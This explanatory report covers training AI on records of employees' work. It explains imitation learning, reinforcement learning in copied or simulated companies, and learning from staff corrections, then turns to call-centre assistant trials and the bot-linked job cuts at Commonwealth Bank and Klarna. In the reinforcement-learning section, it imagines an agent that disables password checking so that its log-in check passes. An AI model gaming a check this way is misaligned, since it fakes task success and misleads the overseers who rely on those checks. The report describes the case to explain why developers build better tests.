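# Using workers' data to build AI that replaces their tasks

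## How records of work become training data

Companies increasingly train artificial intelligence (AI) on records of their employees' work, such as the messages they write and the calls they answer, and the resulting systems can take over some of that work. Meta told its American staff in April 2026 that it would record their keystrokes and screens to train AI, according to Token Runner's *Teaching AI to Do Your Job* (2026). In August, Google outbid a data company for the staff messages of the bankrupt Spirit Airlines, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Rise of Startup Data Sales to AI Labs* (2026). An employer usually owns the records that staff produce on the job, but ownership does not settle whether the employer may use them to build a system that does the staff's work.

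A job is made up of tasks, such as answering a billing question. An AI system can be an assistant, which helps a worker do a task, or a substitute, which does the task in the worker's place. The same trained model can serve as either. It is an assistant while it drafts replies for a support worker to check, and it becomes a substitute once the company lets it send them unchecked. The worker may still have a job made up of the remaining tasks.

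Much of what an employer would like to copy is tacit knowledge, skill that people use but have not written down and often cannot fully explain. A support worker can learn the refund procedure from a manual, but only experience teaches her to recognise when a caller asking about a refund really wants to cancel. Recording work can help an employer copy such skills, because they can leave traces in the record even if nobody can explain them.

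In the 1940s, the engineers Lowell Holmes and Lawrence Peaslee built a control system called record-playback at General Electric (GE) in Schenectady, New York. It taped the movements of a machine tool as a machinist operated it, then drove the tool from the tape. By 1947 it could repeat the movements to within a thousandth of an inch. The historian David Noble describes the project in *Forces of Production* (2011, first published in 1984). According to Peaslee, the tape recorded even unconscious actions, such as the small adjustments a machinist makes as a cutting tool wears down. GE barely tested this, since its engineers did the machining for the laboratory recordings themselves and did not tell the union about the project. After 1949 the company dropped record-playback for numerical control, in which programmers write out the tool's movements as instructions. Potential buyers had complained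 about accuracy and complexity, but Noble puts more weight on control of the shop floor, because every new part needed a new recording and management would have kept depending on its machinists. In an exchange of letters about the book, Kuttner, the president of a tool-and-die firm, and James Fallows, who had reviewed it, both objected to the idea that automation strips workers of skill. Kuttner wrote that the aerospace plants in question held fewer than 10% of numerically controlled machines. Fallows admired the history but thought the claim about skill overstated.

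### What each kind of record teaches

Worker data means any record a worker's activity leaves behind. Each kind carries different information and has its own gaps.

| Record | What a model can learn from it | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Finished documents and code | What acceptable work looks like: format, tone, level of detail | The steps and the rejected drafts |
| Messages and email | How colleagues find missing facts, divide up a problem and settle on an answer | Anything they said aloud or did on screen |
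| Call transcripts | How a conversation gets from a complaint to a resolution, and which wording helps | What the worker looked up during the call |
| Clicks, keystrokes and screenshots | The order of operations in a program, down to the menu and the field | The reason for each step |
| Corrections and ratings | Which of two outputs is better, and where the model goes wrong | Cases the model never attempted |
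| Video of movement | How hands, tools and objects move during physical work | Force and touch |

Clicks and screenshots are the work records closest to a demonstration, which is a recording of a person doing a task, used to train a model to do the same. *OpenCUA* (2025) describes a tool that records people at their desktop computers to provide training data for AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps and use software as a person would. Each recording consists of an instruction followed by alternating screenshots and actions. The tool converts a mouse movement into the command moveTo(x, y) and typed text into write(text), so that an agent can later issue the same commands.

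Buyers pay more for complete records of work. People in the Chinese data trade quoted prices of 1,000 to 3,000 yuan for one trace of a user's behaviour and about 10,000 yuan for a workplace record that includes every operation, according to the technology site 虎嗅网 (Huxiu) in *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026). Volume seems to matter less for messages. Nick Heiner of the data company Surge AI said one firm's chat history can be worth more than another's chat, email and calendars combined if its conversations have variety and depth, Newsroom America reports. Video needs extensive conversion before a robot can use it. One project turned roughly 1,900 hours of first-person footage into more than 18,000 hours of training data in a robot's format, according to Lorica's *Something changed in how AI gets fed* (2026).

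### One IT ticket, four records

Records that reveal little on their own can show a whole piece of work when combined. *报价30万美元！AI开始“吃”倒闭公司的聊天记录了* (2026), from the Chinese news portal 凤凰网 (Phoenix), gives the example of an employee who cannot log in to a website. An IT ticket records the problem, engineers discuss the cause in the company chat, an email contains the fix, and the code repository holds the related software change.

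Suppose the cause was a recent update that stopped the site from recognising email addresses typed with capital letters. The ticket describes the problem but not the solution, and a reader who saw only the code change, a single line that converts addresses to lower case, would have to guess what problem it solved. In chronological order, the four records form one complete demonstration: the complaint, the questions that narrowed it down, the repair and the reply to the employee. Anyone with a copy of the old code can also check that logging in with a capitalised address fails before the change and works after it.

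These records still leave out some of the skill. An engineer might suspect an update at once because a similar one caused trouble two years earlier, but type only "check Tuesday's release". The chat records her conclusion but not the experience behind it. A model has to learn such hunches from many tickets, if it learns them at all.

Developers can train a model on this material in three ways, and they often combine them.

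### Imitating what the worker did

The first method is imitation. A developer splits the combined record into steps and pairs each situation with the action the worker took. In the first pair, the situation is the text of the ticket and the action is the engineer's question about which address the employee typed. In the next, the situation includes the employee's answer, and the action is a search through recent updates. The model assigns a probability to every possible action in each situation, and training adjusts the model until the worker's choices become likely.

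Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, a paper from Meta and Ohio State University, give the quantity that training makes as small as possible:

L(θ) = − Σ log π_θ(aᵢ | sᵢ), summed over i = 1, 2, …, N

Here N is the number of recorded steps, and i is the number of a given step. The situation sᵢ is all the information available to the model at step i, and aᵢ is the action the worker took. The policy π is the model's rule for choosing actions, and θ is the set of adjustable numbers inside the model that determine the policy. So π_θ(aᵢ | sᵢ) is the probability that the model gives to the worker's action in that situation. The logarithm of a probability is zero or negative, so the minus sign turns the sum into a penalty, L, called the loss. A step adds about 0.1 to the loss if the model gives the engineer's question a probability of 0.9, and 2.3 if the probability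 is 0.1.

The formula doesn't measure whether the worker's action was a good one. It gives a clumsy reply as much weight as an excellent one, so the quality of the trained model depends heavily on whose records the employer uses and which of them it throws out. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of machine learning for robots, warns that demonstrations may contain errors and a mixture of personal styles. It adds that a low loss on held-back examples does not guarantee success at the whole task.

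Models trained on records of work are also less reliable on long tasks. A model that picks the right action 99 times in 100 would complete a 50-step task without a mistake only about 60% of the time, even if its mistakes were independent. In practice, one mistake makes others more likely. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) explains that an early error takes the model into a situation that the expert rarely or never met, where its choices are less accurate, and the next error takes it further away. For example, if an engineer never opens the wrong settings page, the model has no record of how to get back from it.

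Zhang and colleagues tried to fill this gap without more recordings. In each situation in the expert data, they let the model try other actions and trained it on what happened next, such as the error message that follows an invalid date in a flight booking. Across eight test environments, this method beat pure imitation, and it did as well or better with half the expert data or less. An employer using such methods would need fewer recordings of its staff to get the same result, though it would still need some to start from.

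### Practising in a copy of the company

In reinforcement learning, the second route, a model learns by trial and error and a score replaces the worker's example. To use the log-in ticket this way, a developer would:

1. rebuild the company's ticket queue, chat and code in a closed copy, as they stood before the repair;
2. give an AI agent the ticket and access to the tools an engineer would have;
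3. let the agent attempt the repair many times;
4. run an automatic check after each attempt, and award one point if an address with capitals now works and none if it does not;
5. adjust the model so that the actions in successful attempts become more likely.

The agent doesn't need to see the engineer's repair, and it may find a different one. Workers' records still supply the setting, the problem and the evidence of what counts as solved.

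The result then depends on the check. An agent that switched off password checking would also let the employee log in and earn the point, so the developer needs a second test to confirm that wrong passwords still fail. Flawed checks are common even in well-known collections. 虎嗅网 reports that OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of programming problems drawn from real software repairs, and that an inspection of 138 of the problems found substantive faults in 59.4%. Plenty of office work has no ready check. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a web form that appears to go through but doesn't show whether each field was filled in correctly.

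Developers can also invent companies for AI agents to practise in. *EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (2026) presents a simulated retailer with more than 2,500 linked records, including customers, orders and warranty policies, and 23 software tools for the agent to use. Its designers added conflicting timestamps and incomplete records to imitate the messy records of a real business. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) uses generated companies with their own tickets, sales calls and chats. Because the designers hold all the underlying records, their code can compute the correct answer to a question such as which customer has filed the most tickets. *MiniCorp* (2026) explains that developers use simulation because long-run data from real companies are scarce, costly and often restricted by privacy rules.

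Employers and AI developers would have much less reason to use real employees' messages if simulated companies were good enough substitutes, but there is little evidence on whether they are. *WorkWorlds* (2026), which proposes its own simulated workplace, criticises two earlier ones for lacking a history of past operations and the differing views found among a real company's employees. A *Forbes* article excerpted in beSpacific's *AI's New Training Data* quotes the view that accurate tests of a model require the noise of real workplaces. Surge AI buys company data to build practice environments, which the industry calls gyms. Such purchases show that buyers expect real data to give them an advantage. But according to Newsroom America's summary of *MIT Technology Review*'s reporting, no company has released tests that compare training on real workplace data with the alternatives. The size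 of any advantage is therefore unknown outside the firms that have measured it.

### Learning from staff corrections

The third route, correction by staff, starts once a model is in use. Suppose the model answers the log-in ticket with advice to reset the password. The engineer rejects the draft and writes that the site has a fault with capital letters. The company now has a situation, a bad answer and a better answer, and can train the model to prefer the better one. Corrections also address a weakness of plain imitation, because they come from situations the model itself gets into. Robotics researchers use the same principle. *Physical AI* describes interactive methods in which an expert supervises the model in the states it reaches by its own actions.

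Airbnb's paper *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of such a system with 40 customer support workers and more than 5,000 live cases. For each customer message, the system offered two draft replies. The worker marked which was better and by how much, recorded whether she had used it and why, rated the documents the model had drawn on, and flagged missing knowledge. Each worker did this for about 11 cases a day alongside ordinary duties. Airbnb then retrained the model on the results within weeks, while its older process had taken three months.

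Human judges preferred the retrained system's replies in 60% of comparisons, against 33% for the original's, and the helpfulness score rose from 0.658 to 0.713. A model trained on annotations made after the live conversations reached 0.691, so much of that gain did not depend on live correction. The test cases also came from the live programme, which may have favoured the model trained on it. Airbnb ran the system as an assistant throughout, and support workers decided whether to use each draft.

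The request to flag missing knowledge captured more tacit skill than the other requests, because it covered unrecorded practices that staff relied on to help customers. In a further experiment on about 2,000 cases, Zhao and colleagues compared annotations made during a case with those made afterwards. The timing made almost no difference for most questions, but for missing knowledge, agreement with the reviewers' assessment was 76.5% when staff answered during the case and 63.9% when they answered afterwards. A likely reason is that people soon forget what they drew on to solve a problem, which would give an employer who wants that knowledge a reason to collect it during the work.

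## A support assistant trained on the best agents' conversations

Airbnb's trial tested whether staff corrections improved a model's drafts. In *Generative AI at Work* (2023; final version in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, 2025), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond measured how a similar assistant affected the people who used it. They followed 5,172 customer support workers, known in the industry as agents, at a large, unnamed software company. Most of the workers were in the Philippines, and they answered technical questions from owners of small American businesses by text chat. A chat lasted about 40 minutes on average, mostly spent finding out what was wrong.

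The best workers asked more questions before they offered a solution. This took more time at first but kept them from solving the wrong problem. Managers struggled to teach the habit. They coached each worker once a week, could review only a few chats, and often pointed to a poor result, such as a long handling time, without explaining how to improve it.

### Extra weight for top performers

The company bought its assistant from an AI supplier, which built it on OpenAI's language model GPT-3. The supplier trained the model further on past support chats, labelled with outcomes such as whether the worker solved the problem and how long it took. It gave extra weight to chats by top performers. Another round of training favoured replies that showed empathy or cited the right technical documents, and discouraged unprofessional language.

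The simplest way to favour some workers is to multiply each term of the imitation loss by a weight, wᵢ:

L(θ) = − Σ wᵢ log π_θ(aᵢ | sᵢ)

If top performers' replies have a weight of 3 and everyone else's have a weight of 1, a reply that the model gives a low probability adds three times as much to the loss when a top performer wrote it. Training then makes the model write more like top performers.

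During a live chat, the assistant showed suggested replies and links to internal documentation to the worker but not the customer. One suggested opening was "I can definitely assist you with this!", a type of phrase associated with good outcomes in the past chats. Workers could send, edit or ignore a suggestion, and on average they followed 38% of suggestions. The assistant offered nothing on topics where it had too little training data.

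### What the staggered rollout made possible

The company could not give everyone the assistant at once. Each worker first had to attend a three-hour online session, only two people taught these sessions, and the budget capped the number of users. To avoid disrupting service, managers sent members of the same team to different sessions. The share of workers with access in an average team rose from about 5% in October 2020 to 70% by January 2021. So for several months, some people had the assistant while others with the same job in the same office did not.

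A plain comparison of users with non-users would still mislead. Workers who eventually got the assistant were already resolving 2.0 problems an hour beforehand, against 1.7 for those who never got it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore compared changes over time, a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose one worker gets access in November and goes from 2.0 problems an hour to 2.4, while a teammate who is still waiting goes from 2.0 to 2.1. The teammate's improvement shows what would probably have happened anyway, which leaves 0.3 as the effect of the assistant. The full version makes this comparison across all workers and months at once:

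yᵢₜ = αᵢ + δₜ + β·AIᵢₜ + γ·Xᵢₜ + εᵢₜ

Here yᵢₜ is the number of problems worker i resolves per hour in month t. Lasting differences between workers are captured by αᵢ, and δₜ captures anything that affects everyone in a given month, such as tax season. AIᵢₜ is 1 if the worker has the assistant that month and 0 otherwise. Xᵢₜ is months of experience, γ is the effect of that experience, and εᵢₜ is the variation the other terms don't explain. The goal is to estimate β, the effect of the assistant.

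The method assumes that users and non-users would have improved at the same rate without the assistant. That may not hold here, because managers chose who went first and may have picked people who were about to improve. As a check, the authors repeated the analysis using the date when the first member of a worker's team got access, which depends less on the individual. The effects on speed barely changed, and the effect on problems resolved per hour was larger, at 0.55 instead of 0.30. The company had also run a randomised pilot with about 50 workers in August 2020, with similar results. But the authors had no records identifying the pilot's control group, so they compared the pilot's users with all other workers, which loses much of the benefit of randomising.

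### Large gains for novices, almost none for the best

The assistant raised the number of problems agents resolved per hour by 15% on average. Press reports from 2023 give 14%, the figure in the paper's first draft.

| Measure | Average before | Change with the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Problems resolved per hour | 1.97 | +0.30 (15%) |
| Time per chat | 43 minutes | −3.7 minutes (about 9%) |
| Chats per hour | 2.4 | +0.37 (15%) |
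| Share of chats resolved | 82% | +1.3 points (not statistically significant) |
| Customer satisfaction (share who would recommend the worker minus share who would not) | 80 | No significant change |

Most of the gain came from finishing chats sooner and handling more at once, with no measurable loss of quality on average.

The effect varied widely between workers. The researchers ranked them by a combined score for speed, resolution rate and customer satisfaction before they got the assistant. The weakest fifth resolved 36% more problems an hour with it. The strongest fifth showed no significant change on that measure, and their resolution rates and satisfaction scores fell slightly. Among workers of similar skill, those with less experience also gained more. People in their first month resolved 0.7 more problems an hour. Those with more than a year in the job finished chats a little faster,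 but the quality of their work fell slightly and they resolved no more problems an hour.

New workers started out solving about 1.8 problems an hour. With the assistant, they reached 2.5 in two months instead of eight to ten.

Some of the weak performers' apparent gains from the assistant may be recovery from a bad spell that would have happened anyway. Plots of performance before and after adoption show no strong sign of this. A later randomised trial at Alibaba, discussed below, provides stronger evidence against it, because weak workers in the control group had the same chance to recover.

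### Did the skill really move?

These results fit the idea that the assistant passed the top performers' methods on to novices. But a tool that writes polished English and finds the right document would also help novices most, no matter whose chats it was trained on. The assistant did make workers' English more fluent, especially in the Philippines.

For more direct evidence, the authors compared the text that strong and weak workers wrote, on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning. Similarity rose from 0.55 without the assistant to 0.61 with it. For comparison, a strong worker's own chats from before and after adoption scored 0.67. Weak workers' writing changed more than strong workers' writing did, so the weak workers seem to have started writing more like the strong ones. The authors call this evidence only suggestive, because the topics of the chats may have changed too.

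Workers also saved 14% of their time on moderately rare problems, compared with about 10% on payroll and account questions, which make up half of all chats. A single worker may rarely see such a problem, but the model has trained on many colleagues' attempts to solve it.

The assistant sometimes stopped working for minutes or hours, once because an engineer's load test crashed it. These outages made it possible to test whether workers had learned anything themselves. During outages, workers who had used the assistant for only a month were not much faster than before they got it. After three months, they were faster even without its suggestions. The improvement appeared only among people who had followed the suggestions closely from the start. Outages were rare, so the estimates are noisy, and the data covered only the length of these chats, not whether the problem was solved. Still, the novices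 seem to have learned some of the skill themselves, and they can take it with them to another employer.

### Politer customers and fewer departures

Swearing and messages typed in capitals are routine in customer support, but customers treated workers better once the assistant was in use. The tone of their messages improved by 0.18 on a scale from −1 to 1, or half a standard deviation, and requests to speak to a manager fell by almost 25%.

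Among workers with less than six months' experience, the rate of leaving fell from 25% to about 15%. The evidence for this result is weaker than for the ones on productivity. A person leaves only once, so the study could not compare the same worker before and after getting the assistant, and the company may have given it first to people it expected to stay.

### A larger trial at Alibaba

*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial on Taobao, Alibaba's main shopping site. In early 2024 the company gave 2,895 of 5,940 recently hired support workers an assistant for four weeks. Alibaba had trained the assistant on service chats, order details and customer information, and it suggested what the problem was and how to solve it. Random assignment kept managers' choice of workers from biasing the comparison.

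Like the earlier study, the trial found that weaker workers gain most. It also found a clearer decline in quality among the best. Customers of the top fifth of workers gave lower ratings and came back more often with the same problem. These workers handled several chats at once, and the assistant seems to have led them to spend longer away from each one. In the software company's data, the top performers' quality also fell, but only slightly.

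Average gains were much smaller at Alibaba. Access to the assistant shortened chats by 1.1%, compared with about 9% at the software company. Ratings rose by 0.04 points on a five-point scale, and the share of customers who returned within three days did not change. The gains were smaller partly because workers used the suggestions in only about a fifth of chats. Ni and colleagues estimate that using them in every chat would have shortened chats by 4.1%, still less than half the reduction at the software company. Taobao's chats were also simpler, lasting about eight minutes and following standard procedures, so there was less expert diagnosis to copy.

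Ni and colleagues report that another field study of support staff, by Zhang and Narayandas, also found larger gains for less experienced workers. However, they also cite researchers who warn that generative AI may favour experienced workers where it adds to their expertise instead of replacing it. The finding that AI narrows the gap between less and more experienced workers is therefore well supported for customer support but may not hold in other occupations.

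The trials show that novices gain from an assistant built on their colleagues' chats. But neither the software company nor Alibaba compared an assistant trained mainly on the best staff with one trained on everybody, so the trials don't show how much of that gain depends on the top performers. A company would need to know this to work out what those workers' chats are worth.

### Whether the top performers were paid

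The top performers supplied many of the examples that trained the assistant and got little from it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no individual pay records, so they could not tell whether the company rewarded these agents. Workers received an hourly wage plus bonuses for hitting targets such as chats per hour, and managers estimated that bonuses made up 20% to 40% of take-home pay. These bonuses reward an agent for answering a customer well, but pay nothing extra when the same answer helps train a model that thousands of colleagues use.

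Managers thought the assistant might have raised bonuses by helping people reach their targets. They also said companies commonly raise targets when too many people meet them. If that happened, a top performer whose output had not changed would earn less.

The authors suggest that companies may need to pay people for contributing to model training. Brynjolfsson raised the issue in an interview for GBH's *This company adopted AI. Here's what happened to its human workers* (2023). He said a good answer used to help one worker and one customer, but "now that good answer gets amplified and used by people throughout the organization." In *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson go further and propose intellectual property protection for workers' expertise.

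The company has its own reason to care, because later versions of the model will have less to learn from if the best workers stop coming up with new answers. Top performers followed the assistant's suggestions more and more often, even though this slightly lowered the quality of their chats, and the supplier kept using those chats for training. The authors saw no sign during the study that later versions were less useful, since workers who received them gained as much in their first month as earlier users. One manager told them that some contact centres already ask skilled workers to review the assistant's suggestions and write better ones.

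### How copying a skill can make it cheaper

An experienced worker can ask for higher pay partly because she is hard to replace. At the software company, the assistant brought new workers up to speed months sooner, so losing an experienced worker would cost the company less. This gives her less bargaining power, even though her skill is as useful as before.

*Labor as Capital* (Cullen, Li and Li, 2025) sets out this argument in a formal model. Danielle Li also co-wrote the call-centre study. In the model, a company and its workers bargain over pay, and records of their current work improve the AI system that the company can fall back on later. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a worker produces $100 of value an hour and the company would get nothing from her position without her. If the two sides split the gain equally, she earns $50. The company then trains a system on her chats, and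 a novice using it would bring in $60 an hour after the novice's wage. Keeping the experienced worker now adds only $40, so an equal split gives her $20. She does the same job as well as before, but the company keeps $80 instead of $50.

The model has only one employer. If rival companies want the same skill and have no comparable system, they can bid her pay back up. The study of the software company has no data on wages or hiring, so it can't show how large the effect is in practice. GBH describes Brynjolfsson as somewhat sceptical that AI would lower the reward for experience. Autor and Thompson (2026) take the risk more seriously. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, they warn that AI could lower the value of many people's expertise while raising that of a few, though they also expect it to open some skilled occupations to more people.

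Workers who expect to lose bargaining power have a reason to share less of what they know. Cullen and colleagues tested this with 1,039 full-time American workers, some of whom watched a video explaining that employers can train AI on records of their work. These workers scored 35% higher on an index of unwillingness to share knowledge with their employer than people who saw a similar video without that information. The index measured only stated intentions, but a later version of the experiment offered 971 people a $10 bonus to let their past survey answers be used. *The Hidden Economics of Workplace AI*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, reports that 41% of those who learned about AI training turned down the bonus, compared with 25% of the others. Support workers have less room to refuse because their employer records every chat automatically, but they could still decline to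 write better suggestions or explain their methods.

### From suggesting replies to sending them

The software company used its system only to assist agents, and the system ran on a GPT-3 model from 2020 and 2021 that was far weaker than the models of 2026. The company's products and customers' questions were also fairly stable, so past chats were a better guide than they would be in a fast-changing business. Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculate that the company could have handled the same number of problems with 12% fewer hours of work. They did not observe whether it cut staff, and better support might lead customers to ask for help more often. They also note that companies might later build systems that replace support workers altogether.

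In August 2024, Alibaba tested an AI agent as a partial substitute for support workers. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the randomised trial, which included 647 Taobao support workers. For 302 of them, the agent wrote directly to customers in standard cases, which made up less than 10% of all chats. These workers supervised the agent's chats, took over when something went wrong, and handled all other cases. Alibaba counted the agent's chats towards their pay as if they had done the work alone.

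Chats became shorter and customers returned about as often as before, but ratings fell substantially for the cases the AI agent could take. Workers could usually rescue a chat when the problem was too hard for the AI agent. They did worse when the software called them in because the customer was already angry, writing fewer messages and making less effort to find a solution. Results were better when workers spotted trouble themselves and stepped in early. Workers gave more attention to the cases they still handled alone, switching away from them less often.

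## Customer service bots that replaced staff at Commonwealth Bank and Klarna

Alibaba kept its support workers to supervise the AI agent in its trial. Commonwealth Bank of Australia, the country's largest lender, tried to cut 45 support jobs within weeks of introducing a bot, but reversed the decision in August 2025. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, handed most of its customer chats to an AI assistant in 2024 and began recruiting people again the next year. Good evidence that people who lost their jobs had helped build the software exists only for Commonwealth Bank.

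### Scripts and tests by bank staff

Kathryn Sullivan worked at Commonwealth Bank for 25 years. She spent the last few years in a team that wrote scripts and procedures for the bank's new messaging system, according to the Finance Sector Union's *CBA's AI debacle a case study in what not to do*. SBS's *Kathryn lost her banking job to a chatbot* reports that her work included testing the responses of a chatbot called Bumblebee. She expected to move to another role after that. In July 2025 the bank told her and 44 colleagues that it no longer needed their roles.

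Nicole McPherson, an official of the union, writes that all 45 had "unknowingly been training the chatbot" (McPherson, in *An industry at risk*). But Sullivan says she knew she was building a chatbot and looked forward to handing it her menial tasks, though she never thought it could complete a whole conversation. She and her colleagues were more worried that the bank would move their jobs overseas. *Commonwealth Bank Redundancies* (McGrath-Cohen and Marin-Guzman, 2025) reports that other workers also said they had trained the chatbots without realising they would lose their jobs as a result. The complaint is that the bank gave no warning of what the work would lead to. Nobody has described secret recording, and there is no count of how many of the 45 did this kind of work.

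Workers can pass their skills to a chatbot by writing scripts, without any of the three training methods described earlier. A script for a lost bank card might list the messages that should trigger it, the questions to ask and the replies to give. An experienced worker might have learned to ask whether the customer used the card that morning, because many "lost" cards turn up in a shop. Once she adds that question to the script, the chatbot can ask it of every customer.

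The bank built its current system with Microsoft, which describes how the two companies moved nearly 700 existing chatbot topics onto a new platform and launched a generative AI chatbot in November 2024. A central AI agent works out what a customer wants and chooses who or what should respond:

- A conversational AI answers simple questions.
- For questions about the bank's public information, the system looks up the relevant content and bases its answer on it, a method called retrieval-augmented generation.
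- Regulated matters, such as a fraud dispute, follow a fixed sequence of steps.
- A person takes over sensitive conversations, while an AI assistant supplies summaries and possible replies.

Microsoft does not say who wrote the 700 topics, and its description does not mention training on employees' past chats or calls. The sources document staff scripting and testing at Commonwealth Bank, but not training on staff transcripts like that in the call-centre study.

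The story that workers trained their own replacement has another gap. Sullivan worked on the messaging chatbot, but the bank linked the 45 job cuts to a separate bot that answered the phone. Press reports often treat the two bots as one, though no public evidence shows that the phone bot used the messaging team's scripts.

### The case for cutting 45 jobs

At Commonwealth Bank's annual meeting in October 2024, chief executive Matt Comyn played down a press report that AI would eventually replace many of the bank's 2,400 contact centre staff. He said it would take time before the bank could be confident of managing the risks at scale, according to the technology news site Information Age. The bank's phone bot went live in June 2025. It identified each caller's problem and passed the caller to a suitable specialist, according to iTnews' *CBA AI 'voice bot' deployment linked to review of 45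 roles*.

Commonwealth Bank announced the cuts in late July. The union counted 90 affected roles and attributed 45 of them to the phone bot. The 90 included messaging specialists whose work the bank also did in India. A bank spokesperson said that automating simple queries let staff concentrate on complex ones "that need empathy and experience."

Commonwealth Bank claimed that the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union asked for proof and got none, according to its *We're disputing CBA's anti-jobs agenda in Fair Work*. The union also asked how the bank had chosen which roles to cut, but was not told.

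Even if calls did fall by 2,000 a week, that was a weak basis for cutting 45 jobs. Microsoft says the contact centre receives 50,000 phone calls a day, so the fall would be less than 1%, which is easy to confuse with ordinary variation. The labour saved also looks small. If the 45 jobs were full time at 38 hours a week, they supplied 1,710 hours of work a week, and each avoided call would have had to take 51 minutes to free that much time. The bank may have had other reasons to think it needed fewer people, but it did not publish its calculation.

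### The union's challenge and the bank's apology

Staff told the union that calls were increasing. The bank was offering overtime and had told team leaders to answer phones, according to the Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong*. The union filed two disputes, one over the 45 roles and another over jobs it said the bank had declared redundant and then advertised overseas. It took the bank to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal, for refusing to disclose call volumes.

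In August, after a three-week review and a few days before the next hearing, the bank withdrew the cuts. A spokesperson told Information Age that the bank's initial assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that this error meant the roles were not redundant. The bank apologised to the 45 employees and let them choose whether to keep their role, move to another or leave with a payment. According to the union, management admitted it had not properly considered that the rise in calls would continue for months.

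Sullivan told the bank's 2025 annual meeting that, after the reversal, some people had been offered different jobs from the ones they lost. Chairman Paul O'Malley replied, "We made a mistake." By February 2026 the bank said that the matter was resolved and that a memorandum from the Commission reflected this, according to Cyber Daily's *CBA announces 'Australia-first' AI plan, but has it learnt from its mistakes?* (2026).

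### Commonwealth Bank in late 2026

The bank kept expanding its use of AI after the apology. Its platform handles more than two million voice and messaging conversations a month. Microsoft reports that in May 2026, about 84.6% of self-service messaging conversations were resolved without leaving the messaging channel. That figure excludes phone calls, and it may be too generous because Microsoft does not explain whether customers who give up count as resolved. The bank plans to extend the system beyond retail banking, according to iTnews' *CBA to take AI orchestration agent beyond its retail bank*. By October it had also given selected customers an AI chat in its app that can use their banking details, according to Murdoch and Thomas (2026) in *CBA chief Matt Comyn says Australia must retain economic value of AI*.

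Commonwealth Bank has cut many more jobs than the 45 it restored. By September, the union had counted more than 1,000 job cuts in 2026, according to Information Age's *Commonwealth Bank tech staff hit by fresh job cuts* (2026). The bank said more than 500 of the people affected had moved to other roles there. These cuts are weak evidence about customer service bots, because most of the jobs in the rounds described were in technology. The union accused the bank of advertising similar roles in India, which the bank denied. In November, a parliamentary committee called in the heads of Australia's four largest banks. The cuts were likely to take up much of the two-day hearing, according to AAP's *Bank bosses face inquiry over AI and offshore job cuts* (2026).

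In 2025, according to McPherson, the bank maintained that it had no duty to consult workers until it had decided to introduce the bot. It has since begun talking to several teams before expected AI changes. In the team that collects overdue debts, for instance, workers can ask about retraining or volunteer for redundancy before the bank announces anything. McPherson calls this a substantial change but says the union will need to watch how the bank carries it out.

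### Klarna's 700 agents

In February 2024 Klarna announced that its assistant, built with OpenAI, had held 2.3 million conversations in its first month, or two-thirds of the company's customer service chats. Klarna said the assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. It also said customers were as satisfied as with human agents and got their problems solved in under 2 minutes instead of 11.

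The figure of 700 agents measured workload, not dismissals. Sebastian Siemiatkowski, Klarna's chief executive, wrote at the time that outside contractors employed the roughly 3,000 agents who served its customers. He expected the contractors to move agents to other clients in the short term. His figures suggest the assistant took the easier cases, since it handled two-thirds of the chats but did the work of less than a quarter of the agents.

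Klarna's own workforce shrank over the same period, from 5,527 at the end of 2022 to 3,422 at the end of 2024. Commentators often cite this fall as the effect of the assistant, but three separate changes are involved:

- **Layoffs.** Klarna dismissed about 10% of its staff in 2022, well before it launched the assistant.
- **Attrition.** It later stopped most hiring and left jobs empty when people resigned. Siemiatkowski credited AI with making this possible, but the people who left came from all parts of the company.
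- **Outsourced agents.** Klarna could reduce their number by buying fewer hours from contractors. They never appeared in its headcount, so losing them could not make it fall.

In May 2025 Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that Klarna had given too much weight to cost when it organised customer service, which lowered quality. He wanted customers to always be able to reach a person. Klarna started a small pilot in which people worked remotely with flexible hours, hoping to attract students and people in rural areas. The pilot did not offer the original agents their old jobs back.

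Klarna kept using the assistant. In November 2025 the company said the assistant was doing the work of 853 full-time agents, up from 700, and Klarna's own headcount had fallen to about 2,900. The company brought some people back into customer service, but it also gave AI more of the work and continued to shrink overall.

Klarna did not say in its launch announcement whether it had trained the assistant on agents' past chats or had agents test it. An assistant can answer many routine payment questions from a company's policies and a customer's account records. Klarna's case therefore shows AI taking over support work, but it does not establish that records of agents' work made this possible.

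### What can be inferred from a reversal

A company that restores jobs has admitted that it misjudged how many people it needs, but its software may not have failed. Suppose a contact centre gets 100,000 calls a week and a bot resolves 2,000 of them. If demand then rises by 5% and the bot still resolves 2,000, staff have to handle 103,000 calls. The company needs more people than it did before the bot, even though the bot works as intended.

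The admission that the union attributes to Commonwealth Bank's management fits this explanation because it concerns the rise in calls, not the quality of the bot. McPherson instead writes that the bot could not direct calls effectively, so frustrated customers rang back repeatedly, and that the bank agreed to pause its rollout. The bank publicly apologised only for its assessment of the roles. If management's explanation is right, the bank might have been able to sustain the same cut once demand settled, whereas McPherson's account implies that it needed a better bot first.

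Klarna's reversal is stronger evidence against the software because its chief executive conceded that service had become worse. But he blamed the company's focus on cost, and service can suffer when customers have trouble reaching a person, even if the AI assistant answers simple questions well.

Both reversals show that the firms cut staff too early, given the systems and staffing plans they had at the time. Later systems could still handle the same tasks, and the firms evidently did not rule this out, since both went on to give AI more customer service work.

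Reversals are also easier to see than cuts that last. Commonwealth Bank had announced its redundancies, and a union could challenge them at a tribunal. A company that leaves vacancies unfilled or buys fewer hours from a contractor has no redundancies to announce or withdraw.

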